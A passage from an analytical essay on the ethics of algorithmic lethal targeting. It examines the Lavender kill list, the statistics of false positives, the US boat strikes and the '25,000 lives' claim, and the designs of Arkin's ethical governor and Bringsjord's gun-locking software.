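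The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to look at the intelligence behind the choice. One officer told Abraham that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". He normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

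An officer still approved each killing, but an officer who checks only whether the target is a man relies entirely on the software to determine whether that man is a fighter.

### How a good classifier produces a bad list

Even accurate software can mark many innocent people when most of the people it assesses are innocent. Suppose it assesses a million adults, of whom 3%, or 30,000, are fighters. It correctly flags 90% of the fighters, which puts 27,000 of them on the list. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 970,000 people, which adds 19,400 names. The list then has 46,400 names, and only 58% of them belong to fighters.

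These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common fighters are. If the army used the same software in a region where only 0.3% of adults were fighters, it would flag 2,700 fighters and 19,940 other people, so only 12% of the list would be fighters. That share would also fall if most fighters died or fled and the army kept using the software on the people who remained.

A single "error rate" can therefore be misleading. A 10% error rate may mean that 10% of the people on the list are not fighters, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. It may instead mean that the software flags 10% of the people who are not fighters. In the example above, that would be 97,000 people, and fighters would make up only 22% of the list. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a bombing needs to know the first rate, but a test of the software on known fighters and known civilians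 measures the second.

A human check can improve the list if it uses information the software has missed. Suppose all the fighters in the example are men and half of the 19,400 false positives are women. Removing the women would leave 36,700 names, 74% of them fighters. But if the software has already learned that fighters are men, the list may contain no women. The officer would then approve every name, and still only 58% of them would be fighters.

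Being a fighter is also different from being about to kill someone. In war, armies generally claim the right to kill enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters, whatever each of them is likely to do. The expected-deaths rule instead requires an estimate of how many people a particular man will kill. If there is a 58% chance that he is a fighter, killing him lowers expected deaths only if a fighter like him would otherwise kill more than 1.7 people. The deaths of people around him count too, and Abraham describes the army's policy on casualties as permissive. If bombing his home also kills three members of his family, the figure rises to 6.9. Many low-ranking members probably never kill that many people, and the group may recruit a replacement for anyone who dies.

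### Why the highest estimates are too high

Software could instead estimate how many people each person will kill, and a machine could act on the highest estimates. But the highest estimates are more likely than the rest to be too high.

Imagine 1,000 people who would each kill 0.6 people on average. Software estimates this number correctly for 800 of them, 0.6 too high for 100 and 0.6 too low for the other 100, so its average estimate is correct. A machine that follows the expected-deaths rule kills everyone with an estimate above one, which here means the 100 people whose estimates are too high. By the software's estimates, killing them prevents 120 deaths, but on average it prevents only 60.

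The same thing happens when some of the people are dangerous enough to be killed under the rule. If we add 50 people who would each kill 1.2 people on average, and the software makes the same errors about them at the same rates, the machine kills 145 people, including 45 of the dangerous ones. By the software's estimates, this prevents 177 deaths, for a net gain of 32 lives. It actually prevents 114, for a net loss of 31.

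A statistician can correct for this by moving extreme estimates towards the group's average. In the example, people with an estimate of 1.2 would kill about 0.77 people each on average, because most of them are ordinary people whose estimates are too high. If the software's estimate for them were 0.77, the machine would spare them. It would kill only the five people with an estimate of 1.8, who would kill 1.2 people each on average.

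To make this correction, though, the designer has to know how large the software's errors are and how many people are truly dangerous. An army cannot learn this from people it has already bombed. The problem also tends to grow with the number of people the software assesses. Among a hundred people, the largest error may be modest, but among a million, at least one harmless person will probably have records that make them look extraordinarily dangerous.

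### Fifteen months of boat strikes

The American campaign began on 2 September 2025, when the military killed 11 people on a boat from Venezuela. Two people survived the first attack and were trying to climb back onto the boat when the military struck it again, according to a source in CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*. The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress have insisted that the survivors may still have been in the fight.

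By late January 2026 the US military had confirmed 126 deaths from at least 36 attacks, including ten people whom searchers never found (The Independent, *Death toll from US strikes on alleged drug boats reaches 126 people*). The total passed 200 in May. After a strike on 21 June the military paused for about two months, then killed two men in the eastern Pacific in August (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

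The latest strike, on 30 November, killed six people in the Caribbean and was the first the military had disclosed in a month. The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026) noted that the military had published no evidence against the six. CNN's count, in Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, is 249 deaths and 81 vessels, or about three deaths per vessel. The Associated Press counts at least 246 dead.

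At a press conference in October 2025, Trump defended the strikes by saying that every boat the military knocks out saves 25,000 American lives. He said the strikes may look rough, "but if you lose three people and save 25,000 people". This is close to the reasoning behind the expected-deaths rule.

His administration's legal case does not depend on that number. The administration has told Congress that the United States has been in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels since the first strike. It calls those killed "unlawful combatants" and says it may kill such people without court review. *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (Bertrand, 2026) describes a classified legal opinion that covers a secret list of at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June 2026 that a legal officer has to decide whether each strike is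 lawful.

Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU, have sued to see the opinion. According to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), a federal judge found on 30 September that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes, and ordered the government to give it to him so he could decide whether to release it. The opinion was still secret in late November.

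Many lawyers reject the claim that there is an armed conflict. *Fact-checking U.S. military boat strikes in the Caribbean and Pacific* (Briceño, 2026) quotes critics including Anthony Clark Arend, who teaches international law at Georgetown University. Arend said that the United States could use military force against a foreign vessel on the high seas only if the vessel was carrying out an armed attack on the United States or was about to. *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara, 2026) argues that the strikes unlawfully extend military force into law enforcement.

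Ben Saul, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, concluded in September that the strikes were unlawful and plausibly amounted to crimes against humanity.

### Could one boat cause 25,000 deaths?

If each of the 81 vessels would have caused 25,000 deaths, the strikes have saved about two million lives in fifteen months. *Fact-checking Donald Trump* (Ramirez Uribe, 2025) reports that about 73,000 Americans died of overdoses in the year to April 2025, a rate of about 91,000 in fifteen months. An Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal gives a higher preliminary figure of 97,000 a year, or about 121,000 in fifteen months. The strikes cannot have saved about twenty times as many people as overdoses would have killed.

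The administration has not explained where the number comes from. Ramirez Uribe notes that politicians who make similar claims usually count lethal doses of fentanyl, which they put at two milligrams each. On that basis, 50 grams, about the weight of an egg, would kill 25,000 people. A tonne would kill 500 million, more than the population of the United States. But the lethal dose varies with a person's weight and tolerance, and most doses do not kill anyone.

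When the Associated Press asked for evidence, a White House spokeswoman replied that any boat carrying drugs "has the potential to kill 25,000 Americans or more". That is a weaker claim than Trump's, because potential deaths can far exceed expected deaths. A lorryload of kitchen knives could be used to kill thousands of people, but the expected number of deaths from delivering it is close to zero.

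The boats also probably carry little fentanyl, since most of it enters the United States by land from Mexico. The main illegal cargo on these routes is cocaine, according to The Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply*. The newspaper cites research by the economist Xinming Du, who linked Colombia's cocaine boom to 1,000 to 1,500 American overdose deaths a year. It also reports that world cocaine production quadrupled between 2014 and 2024, to 4,100 tons.

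These figures allow a rough estimate of the deaths that one boat might cause. Production rose by about 3,100 tons, so 1,000 to 1,500 deaths a year works out to between a third and a half of a death per extra ton. In December 2025 a Coast Guard station in Florida found 3,715 pounds of cocaine on one boat, the largest seizure by a station of its kind in 30 years. At that rate, a cargo of that size would cause between half a death and one death.

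This estimate could easily be several times too low. Colombia produced only part of the extra cocaine, and only part of that went to the United States, so each ton that arrived may have done more harm. Multiplying the estimate by five gives roughly four deaths for an unusually large cargo, compared with the three people an average strike kills. The President's figure is still thousands of times higher than this larger estimate.

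His figure also makes evidence about each boat almost irrelevant. The expected-deaths rule requires less certainty about a boat as the supposed number of victims rises, just as the threshold for a police shooting falls when more people are at risk. If a cargo would kill 25,000 people, the rule permits killing a crew of three when there is more than a one in 8,300 chance that the boat is carrying it. For a cargo that would kill four people, the chance must be above 75%, and for one that would kill two, the rule forbids the strike even if the boat is certain to be carrying it.

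The military may not be estimating that chance. Senator Tim Kaine has said that the administration's briefings to Congress did not list the presence of drugs among the criteria for choosing a target, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*. In November a group of Ecuadorian fishermen sued over an attack in March that left two of their crew of 17 severely burned. They allege that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat. Ecuador's navy had searched the boat a few hours earlier and found nothing illegal, as Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports. If the fishermen are right, their boat was a false positive, and a search had already cleared it.

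### Deaths that pass through other people's choices

A boat's drug cargo can lead to an overdose death only after a wholesaler buys it, a dealer sells it, and a user takes it. Trump has called each boat "responsible for the death of 25,000 American people", which leaves out these choices.

A consequentialist can reasonably leave these choices out too. If sinking the boat saves four people, those four lives count, whoever else was involved. The choices affect only the probability of deaths. At a tenth of a gram per dose, a ton of cocaine supplies about ten million doses, nearly all of them survivable.

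But the count goes wrong if a government uses the same deaths to justify several killings, because each death can be prevented only once. Suppose one cargo of drugs will kill four users, and it passes from a grower to a smuggler, a wholesaler and a dealer, who may all share responsibility for those deaths. Killing any one of them would save all four users, so each killing seems to save three lives on balance. If the government kills all of them, it has killed four people to save four.

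The choices matter more for liability to defensive harm. McMahan allows that a person can be liable for harm that others carry out, as when an official's dishonest legal advice leads to torture. Montague says something similar about a man who makes bombs for terrorists. But in both examples the victim has no say in what happens. A man who knowingly takes cocaine has chosen to run the risk, and he may have no complaint against the crew that brought it. Vallentyne counts only harm that infringes somebody's rights, so on his principle this man's death might not count.

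That would be too hasty a conclusion for many overdoses. Addiction can make a choice much less free, and a user who thinks he is buying pure cocaine has not agreed to take fentanyl that a dealer mixed in. But a dealer who adds fentanyl is far more responsible for the death than the sailor who brought in the cocaine. The sailor resembles someone who delivers alcohol to shops, knowing that a few of the customers will drink themselves to death. Cocaine, unlike alcohol, is illegal, but that difference alone seems too small to make the sailor liable to be killed.

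Bazargan's account multiplies the number of deaths by a person's share of responsibility, so the answer can depend heavily on that number. A sailor who was 0.01% responsible for 25,000 unjust deaths would be responsible for the equivalent of 2.5 deaths, and would be liable to be killed. If the cargo would cause four deaths and he was 5% responsible, the equivalent would be only 0.2.

### Would another cargo take its place?

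Destroying a cargo may also prevent fewer deaths than the cargo would have caused, because traffickers may send another that exposes users to the same risk. If they replace three of every four destroyed cargoes, sinking a boat whose cargo would have caused four deaths prevents only one death on average, and the strike kills three people.

The evidence suggests that traffickers have replaced nearly all of what the strikes destroyed. A Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) assessment described by the Washington Post found that cocaine prices rose in the first two months of strikes and then returned to their previous level. Pentagon officials told senators that cocaine was as pure as before. If it had become scarce, dealers would probably have diluted it. Traffickers have switched to aircraft and larger boats and stay close to the coast, where American forces are less likely to fire. An Ecuadorian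 naval intelligence official told the newspaper that for every speedboat the United States destroys, ten other vessels get through.

Seizure figures are harder to interpret. Trump has claimed that drugs arriving by sea are down 97%, and the White House cited a fall in seizures by Customs and Border Protection's air and marine branch as support. But Briceño points out that the Coast Guard, which handles most seizures at sea, has reported a steep rise. Cocaine seizures at the Mexican border were 34% higher in the last three months of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2026). Seizures can rise because more drugs are arriving or because officials are catching a larger share of them, so prices and purity are better evidence.

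Defenders of the boat strikes reply that the strikes deter smugglers. A White House spokeswoman said they had discouraged people from trying to bring drugs into the country, and a Pentagon spokesman said that traffickers' new tactics showed the pressure was working. This is the same kind of argument as the one about kidnappers who give up because they fear the police robots. A senior Colombian official agreed that the strikes had deterred smugglers from using one type of transport. But if smugglers move their cocaine from speedboats to container ports instead, the strikes have not saved any users.

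The strikes may help some traffickers. Investigators usually rely on low-level informants to build cases against their bosses. A DEA official told The Washington Post that the agency is now withdrawing informants so that American attacks do not kill them. If this lets a major trafficker stay in business longer, the deaths that follow count against the strikes.

The fact that others would replace the crew does not excuse them. A man who sells poison cannot defend himself by saying that a rival would have sold it instead. But if a rival would have sold it, the case for killing the seller in defence of others is weaker, because killing him would not protect anyone.

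### Was arrest possible?

Before September 2025, the United States treated smuggling at sea as a crime. The Coast Guard stopped suspected boats and seized their cargo, and the people aboard could face prosecution. Bertrand reports that the Coast Guard still does this in the eastern Pacific without lethal force, while the military blows up boats in the same waters.

Stopping a boat saves the same drug users as sinking it, and the crew survive. The Coast Guard can also search the boat, so a fisherman stopped by mistake loses only an hour or two. Arrests also give investigators witnesses. Walter Olson of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, says the administration has not explained why it could not intercept and search boats it has reason to suspect. American forces briefly held at least three survivors of the strikes and then sent them home, so it is hard to see why they had been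 too dangerous to arrest.

Trump has called the old practice of intercepting boats "totally ineffective", according to Reason's *War on Drugs* (2026). Some boats certainly escape the Coast Guard, so strikes might stop more of them. Under McMahan's test for necessity, the extra protection must justify the extra harm. Suppose the Coast Guard would catch 70% of the boats that the military can hit, and each cargo would cause four deaths. Sinking a boat would then prevent an average of 1.2 more deaths than trying to stop it, assuming no other shipment replaces the lost cargo, and would kill about three people.

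Researchers at Brown University estimate that the operation cost $4.7 billion, or roughly $70 million for each of the 67 strikes the military had carried out by August. American overdose deaths were already falling before the strikes began, and experts consulted by the Associated Press thought that addiction treatment and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, might be among the reasons. Anyone comparing expected deaths should ask how many people the same money would have saved if spent on treatment and naloxone.

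### If the number were right

Several of these objections would disappear if sinking a boat did save 25,000 people, after allowing for replacement. The military's uncertainty about what a boat is carrying would no longer matter much, since even a 1% chance that it was carrying drugs would mean 250 expected deaths. The argument for arrest would also weaken. If the Coast Guard caught 99% of the boats, the 1% that escaped would still cause an average of 250 deaths for every boat the military could have sunk. Arrest would remain the better choice only where it was almost certain to succeed.

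Even if the crew were not liable to any harm, saving 25,000 lives may well justify killing three people as the lesser evil. Rodin would probably still object to killing them intentionally, and someone who thinks that drug users accept their own risk could object too. But many people who believe in moral constraints would accept that they are overridden when thousands of lives are at stake, so the moral case against the strikes depends more on the number of lives saved than some critics suggest.

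If their cargo had already sunk, killing the two survivors of the first strike could not have prevented any overdoses, so the number would not justify it. The Defense Department instead defends the second strike by claiming that the survivors might still have been fighting.

The main legal objection would also stand. Truthout's *Another Trump Administration Boat Strike Claims 4 More Lives* reports Saul's statement that states have no right to use military force on their own against drug cartels, even if the boats are smuggling drugs. Arend's requirement of an armed attack does not depend on how many people die of overdoses. Even if saving enough lives could justify an exception, there is a practical reason to keep such limits. A government can easily claim that a killing saved thousands of lives, and officials kept defending that claim about the boat strikes even though it implied that the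 strikes had saved more people than overdoses would have killed.

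## Two designs for machines that authorise lethal force

In Gaza and in the boat strikes, only people could stop an estimate from leading to a killing. Researchers have designed two systems that would check whether a killing is permissible before a weapon can fire. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in war. Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute proposed software for ordinary guns. Both designs first apply constraints on killing and compare harms only within them, so neither simply follows the expected-deaths rule.

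### Arkin's ethical governor

According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project to the U.S. Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000. The magazine doubted whether the Pentagon would ever use the system. Arkin set out the design in a technical report in 2007. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that controlled a simulated aircraft.

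The governor is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The aircraft's main software proposes an action, such as bombing a convoy, and the governor stands between that software and the weapons. A lethal action must pass several tests before the aircraft can carry it out.

The governor first checks the target's identification. The aircraft's sensors assign each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a number *λ* for how certain the classification is. Before the mission, people set a minimum certainty *τ* for each class. If *λ* is below *τ*, the aircraft may not attack, but it can move to get a better look.

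The governor then checks a list of prohibitions, each a logical statement that is either true or false, and stops the attack if any of them is true. One prohibition forbids an attack if the target is near a cultural landmark. Prohibitions that come from the laws of war stay in the system permanently, while others, such as a ban on attacking outside a marked zone, apply to a single mission.

Even if nothing forbids the attack, the mission's orders must explicitly require it, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist on this partly because it helps to show who is responsible. One person wrote the order to attack this kind of target, and another accepted it before the mission began.

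If *F*₁ to *Fₘ* are the prohibitions and *O*₁ to *Oₙ* are the obligations, the aircraft may fire only if

*λ* ≥ *τ*, and every *F* is false, and at least one *O* is true.

When all this holds, the governor looks for a way to attack without too much harm to civilians. Each target has a rating for military necessity from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low level, 3 and 4 allow a medium level, and 5 allows a high level. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, discards any release position that would break a prohibition, and chooses the remaining position that would do the least harm. If that harm still exceeds what the target's rating allows, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the aircraft does not fire.

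One test scenario resembles an event in 2006, when the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated aircraft finds enemy soldiers in a cemetery inside the zone where it may attack. It identifies them with enough certainty, and its main software proposes to bomb them. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The convoy's rating is 2, so only low collateral damage is acceptable. The governor selects a 500-pound bomb, which the researchers gave a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy. It rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the flats, and finds one that spares both. The governor approves the attack, although the bomb may still kill the people in the taxi.

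The governor accepts the first weapon with an acceptable position, so it never compares the bomb with the weaker weapons. The aircraft also carried Hellfire missiles, which in the researchers' invented figures endanger civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 for the bomb. A missile might well have spared the taxi, but it had only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. A commander who weighed the passengers' lives against that lower chance of success might reasonably prefer the bomb, but the governor does not weigh them because it stops searching once the harm counts as "low".

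### Present targets and given orders

The design uses probability mainly in *λ* and in its estimates of what each weapon will do. Once *λ* passes the threshold, the remaining doubt about the target has no effect. With a threshold of 90%, a 91% identification is treated the same as a 99.9% one. The prototype's prohibitions do not use probabilities. They treat a building as either a hospital or not, although any ban applied to uncertain facts needs a rule for doubtful cases. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume machines will be able to identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty.

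The governor checks what a target is now, where it is, and whether the orders cover it. It does not estimate how many people the target will kill over his lifetime. It would not target a man with a 1% chance of attacking in ten years unless somebody wrote an order to kill such men. If the orders required an attack on everyone on a list like Lavender's, the governor would check each target's surroundings but not whether the list was right. The design therefore leaves the hardest judgement, about who may be killed at all, to the people who write the orders.

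Arkin and colleagues try to make those people take responsibility. Before a mission, a program called the responsibility advisor shows the operator every obligation to use lethal force. The operator has to accept them one at a time and then type his name. During the mission he can stop an attack immediately and without explanation. Overriding the governor to make the robot fire would take two people, ideally the operator and his superior, and the system would report the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

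They add that it may be wise to leave out the power to force an attack, so that the system can err only by not firing. That protects people the robot might wrongly attack, but not people a real attacker is about to kill. They also point out that a robot doesn't need to fire in self-defence, so it can risk destruction to avoid harming civilians.

An experimenter tested the advisor by playing an inexperienced user in only two scenarios, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. It remains unknown whether operators under pressure would read them, since an officer who approves a bombing in 20 seconds could probably tick several boxes in the same time.

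### A gun that locks itself

In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) imagine a different history for the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. As the gunman drives to the shop, an AI system has already determined that he has a rifle in the car. The system, which has also alerted the police, locks the rifle when he tries to use it in the car park. If he attacks people with a knife instead, the officers' own guns stay unlocked, and they may shoot him. A person still decides whether to pull the trigger, so this is not an autonomous weapon, but the software controls who is able to fire.

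In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said that much of his work had used first-order predicate logic. He credited Bringsjord with earlier work in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Bringsjord's system also represents what people know, believe and intend, and reaches its decisions by proving them from stated premises.

To prove that a gun should be locked, the software needs a premise about why killing is wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues propose that killing an innocent person is wrong because it takes away any chance he had of reaching his future goals. In their first simulation, the software used this premise to prove that the gunman must not fire, found no justification that would override the ban, and locked his gun. In the second, it proved that the police were permitted to kill the gunman to save four officers, so their guns had to stay unlocked. On a laptop, the first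 proof took less than a second and the second took three seconds.

These times show that the reasoning can be fast when the software already has the facts in logical form. A working system would have to infer a man's intentions from camera and sensor data, which is much harder. The premise also needs revision. As the researchers summarise it for the simulations, it forbids one person from knowingly preventing another from achieving a goal, unless an override applies. Taken literally, this would forbid winning a race against someone who wanted to win.

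### Can killing a gunman be a side effect?

The override in the second simulation is the doctrine of double effect. This traditional principle permits people to cause some harms as side effects that they may not cause deliberately. In the standard example, a pilot may bomb a weapons factory even though he foresees that some civilians nearby will die, but he may not kill the same number of civilians to demoralise the enemy. In the formal version by Bringsjord and colleagues, an action has to meet these conditions:

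1. It is not a forbidden kind of action.
2. Its good effects exceed its bad effects by more than a set amount, *γ*.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have to act, so the action is unavoidable.

Shooting a gunman does not obviously meet the fourth condition. A defender of the doctrine can say that the police intend only to stop him. If he collapsed and survived, they would have achieved their aim and would not shoot him again. His death would therefore be a side effect of stopping him. Thomas Aquinas defended killing in self-defence in roughly this way.

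But even if his death is a side effect, the bullet stops him by damaging his body. If that damage counts as a bad effect, the fourth condition forbids the shot. The defence is especially strained when police shoot a suspected suicide bomber in the head to keep him from pressing a button. Bringsjord and colleagues weaken it further by writing that officers may save bystanders "by killing the criminal", which treats his death as the means.

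If the condition is read loosely enough to permit shooting the gunman, it could also permit killing the innocent caller with the rigged phone. The robot's designers could claim that they intended only to stop the call and would be glad if the caller survived. If enough people were near the bomb, killing him would also do enough good. The caller differs from the gunman because only the gunman is liable to defensive harm, but none of the five conditions mentions liability. A designer could add it by using the first condition to forbid killing people who are not liable. But liability would then explain why the police may shoot the gunman, and it would hardly matter whether they intended his death.

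If all lives count equally and only one person is in danger, the second condition forbids ordinary self-defence for any positive *γ*, as the expected-deaths rule does. This problem does not arise in the simulation because the police save four officers by killing one man.

The fifth condition ought to rule out killing whenever locking the gun is enough. A man whose rifle is locked cannot shoot anyone with it, and if he has no other weapon the police can arrest him. The lock is the most attractive part of the proposal, because wrongly locking a gun usually does far less harm than wrongly shooting somebody. A mistaken lock can still be fatal if the gun's owner needs it to defend herself.

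Bringsjord and colleagues have not yet expressed the fifth condition in formal logic. It requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if the situation were different, which they describe as difficult and leave for future work. The second simulation therefore does not establish that the police had no alternative. If the man has only a knife, the police may be able to keep their distance, move people away or use a Taser.

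Criminals can also obtain guns without locks. Bringsjord and colleagues discuss the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, in which the killers used smuggled rifles, and reply that an AI system connected to sensors across a city could notice the weapons on the way and obstruct the attackers. Such a system would have to watch a great many people who are not carrying rifles. Another worry is that hackers could remove the software. Bringsjord and colleagues answer that designers could build it into the hardware, but admit that the problem needs more discussion.

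The same approach would work for cars. Bringsjord and colleagues attribute more than 10,000 American deaths in 2017 to drunk driving. Software that disabled a car when its driver was drunk would prevent some of these deaths without killing the driver.

### One gunman and a failed lock

The two designs can lead to different decisions in the same case. Suppose a man raises what looks like a rifle towards a crowd. Software estimates a 92% chance that the rifle is real and he is about to kill four people, and an 8% chance that he is an actor with a replica. The software can send a signal that locks 75% of real rifles, and a rifle that locks immediately sends back a confirmation. A replica has no lock, so it never sends one. A shot from the police would certainly kill the man before he could fire.

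Suppose also that a police force adapts Arkin's governor with a threshold of 90% and an order to shoot anyone who points a rifle at a crowd. For the double-effect design, let *γ* be one life, and assume that stopping the man counts as the aim and his death as a side effect.

The governor permits the shot straight away because the estimate exceeds 90%, the order requires shooting, and no prohibition applies. The prototype compares weapons and firing positions, but it does not look for ways to stop someone without using a weapon. The double-effect design would require the police to try the lock first if it had a working version of its fifth condition.

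Now suppose they try it and receive no confirmation. This happens if the rifle is a replica (8%) or if it is real and the lock fails (0.25 × 92% = 23%). The chance that he is an attacker is now 23/31, or about 74%. The governor would no longer permit the shot. Waiting would cause 23/31 × 4 = 2.97 expected deaths, so shooting him would save 1.97 lives on balance. That is more than *γ*, and the double-effect design would permit the shot, as would the expected-deaths rule.

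| Policy | Total expected deaths | Expected deaths of innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Shoot at once | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Try the lock, then hold fire if it fails | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Try the lock, then shoot if it fails | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Trying the lock before shooting saves many attackers but no actors, because an actor's replica never responds to the lock and the actor still dies. Holding fire when the lock fails saves every actor but leads to nearly one innocent death on average.

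This comparison may be too favourable to the double-effect design. The design's simulations use premises that the software treats as true, and Bringsjord and colleagues do not explain what the software should do with a 74% belief that a man intends to kill. If the software required proof of his intention, the officers' guns might stay locked.

The governor's fixed threshold has its own drawback, because the weight it implies for killing an innocent man rises with the number of people at risk. At a 90% threshold with four people at risk, killing an innocent man counts as 36 times as bad as failing to prevent a death, since 0.9 × 4 equals 36 × 0.1. The multiple is nine with one person at risk and 360 with forty. Someone who believes in a constraint against killing innocent people may want a high multiple, but it is hard to see why it should rise as more people are at risk. A designer could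 instead use a threshold that falls as that number grows, like the one calculated for police shootings.

### Can machines make the necessary judgements?

Both designs depend on facts that are hard for a machine to recognise. A soldier who throws down his rifle to surrender and one who drops it to pick up a grenade may look alike for a second. Arkin's governor includes an instruction to have surrendered or wounded enemies taken prisoner, but the instruction is useful only if the sensors can detect a surrender.

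Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reply that the difficulty of distinguishing civilians from combatants varies with the setting. Civilians are rare or easy to identify in air-to-air combat, underwater and in space. On land, armoured vehicles and artillery have distinctive shapes and heat signatures, so a robot might be able to attack them without identifying individual people. They are also hopeful that robots could recognise pickup trucks with machine guns mounted on the back. That seems less safe, since fighters can hide a gun and civilians can carry a pipe that looks like one.

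Better sensors would not settle the moral judgements. The governor's table has twenty boxes for combinations of military necessity and collateral damage, and somebody has to decide whether the people in the taxi count as low or medium damage. An experienced commander might disagree with the table in a particular case because of something its designers never considered. But people make such judgements inconsistently, and they may be frightened or angry. A table at least applies the same standard every time, and people can inspect and correct it before anyone is hurt.

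### What no program can always decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) offer a mathematical objection in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*. They describe a choice that no computer program can always make correctly, even though it has a right answer and all the relevant information is available.

In one example, an engineer with a criminal past delivers new software for a railway switch. She may have hidden an instruction in it that will send a trolley into a group of workers under certain conditions. A robot has the complete source code and must decide whether to detain her. The robot should detain her if some input would trigger the instruction, and otherwise let her go.

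The argument rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. If a program *A* could, we could write a program *B* that takes a program's code and uses *A* to determine whether that program stops when given its own code as input. *B* then runs forever if *A* outputs yes, and stops if *A* outputs no. When *B* is given its own code, it does the opposite of what *A* predicts, so *A* is wrong about *B* and therefore cannot exist.

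In the railway case, the engineer could take any program *P* and write switch software that reads an input of length *n*, runs *P* for *n* steps, and sends the trolley into the workers if *P* has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, but some input will make it send the trolley into the workers if and only if *P* eventually stops. A robot that could always determine whether such software was safe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

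Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which terrorists have been hacking self-driving cars and crashing whole convoys. Drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect their software, and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. No drone can decide correctly for every possible program.

The proof is sound, but it concerns every possible program and inputs of unlimited length. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases in which a machine must fail may be rare and artificial. If the switch accepts only inputs up to a fixed length and always finishes quickly, a robot can in principle test every input, though this may take too long. At a million tests a second, testing every 40-bit input takes about 13 days, and every 60-bit input more than 36,000 years.

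A robot can also treat any program it cannot verify as unapproved and keep the old switch, so it does not have to classify every program as safe or malicious. Englert and colleagues recommend something similar for autonomous weapons. They argue that manufacturers should have to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. Checking a finished proof is far easier than finding out what an arbitrary program will do.

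The governor's tests are bounded in this way because they check whether a limited number of statements are true. Bringsjord's richer logic has no procedure that answers every question, so its software would need a time limit. If time ran out before the software found a justification for firing, the gun would stay locked. That default is sensible for a suspected murderer's rifle but dangerous for officers under attack, who could not fire back.

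For most decisions about killing, missing information is a greater problem than undecidability. Englert and colleagues describe a villain pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and a bystander who can stop her only by shooting her. The bystander does not know that the switch has rusted and will not move. A computer in the bystander's place could calculate perfectly and still shoot her needlessly if it lacked the information that the switch had rusted.

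### Is delegating the decision itself wrong?

The philosopher Linda Eggert argues that even if a machine identified targets better than any soldier, there would still be a moral reason not to let it decide whom to harm. People can notice what is morally important about a situation, reason about it, and care about getting it right. Current AI systems cannot want to do the right thing, and she thinks we owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents who can. She thinks this is also why we would not appoint even a well-informed psychopath as a judge.

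One reply is that people make the moral decisions when they write the governor's prohibitions and orders, and the machine only applies them. This is partly true, but nobody who wrote the table of acceptable damage was thinking about the particular passengers in this taxi. If no human operator looks at the scene before the bomb falls, nobody considers whether their deaths are justified.

Simpson and Müller discuss the related objection that a killing in war must express some attitude towards the person killed, and that being killed by a robot is therefore disrespectful. They reply that ideas about disrespect change as people get used to a technology. Artillery also kills people whom the gunners never see, and few now think it uniquely disrespectful. This comparison helps answer the objection about disrespect but is less effective against Eggert's argument, because an artillery crew and its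 commander are people who can refuse to fire.

Her argument also reveals a problem for the doctrine of double effect. If killing someone as a means is wrong partly because of the killer's intentions, a robot without intentions might seem to do nothing wrong when it pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. It would be absurd if handing a forbidden killing to a machine made it permissible. Eggert suggests that one way to avoid the problem is to focus on the rights of the people who might be harmed. For Bringsjord's design, this would mean that the third condition could not rely on the software's own intentions.

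She does not claim that her reason against delegation always prevails. She thinks it would be perverse to prefer more wrongful deaths merely so that someone could be held responsible for them. If human soldiers would wrongly kill 100 people and robots would kill ten, saving ninety lives seems much more important than who makes the decision. If the robots would kill 99, her reason could plausibly be strong enough to justify using the soldiers instead.

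### When is some wrongful killing tolerable?

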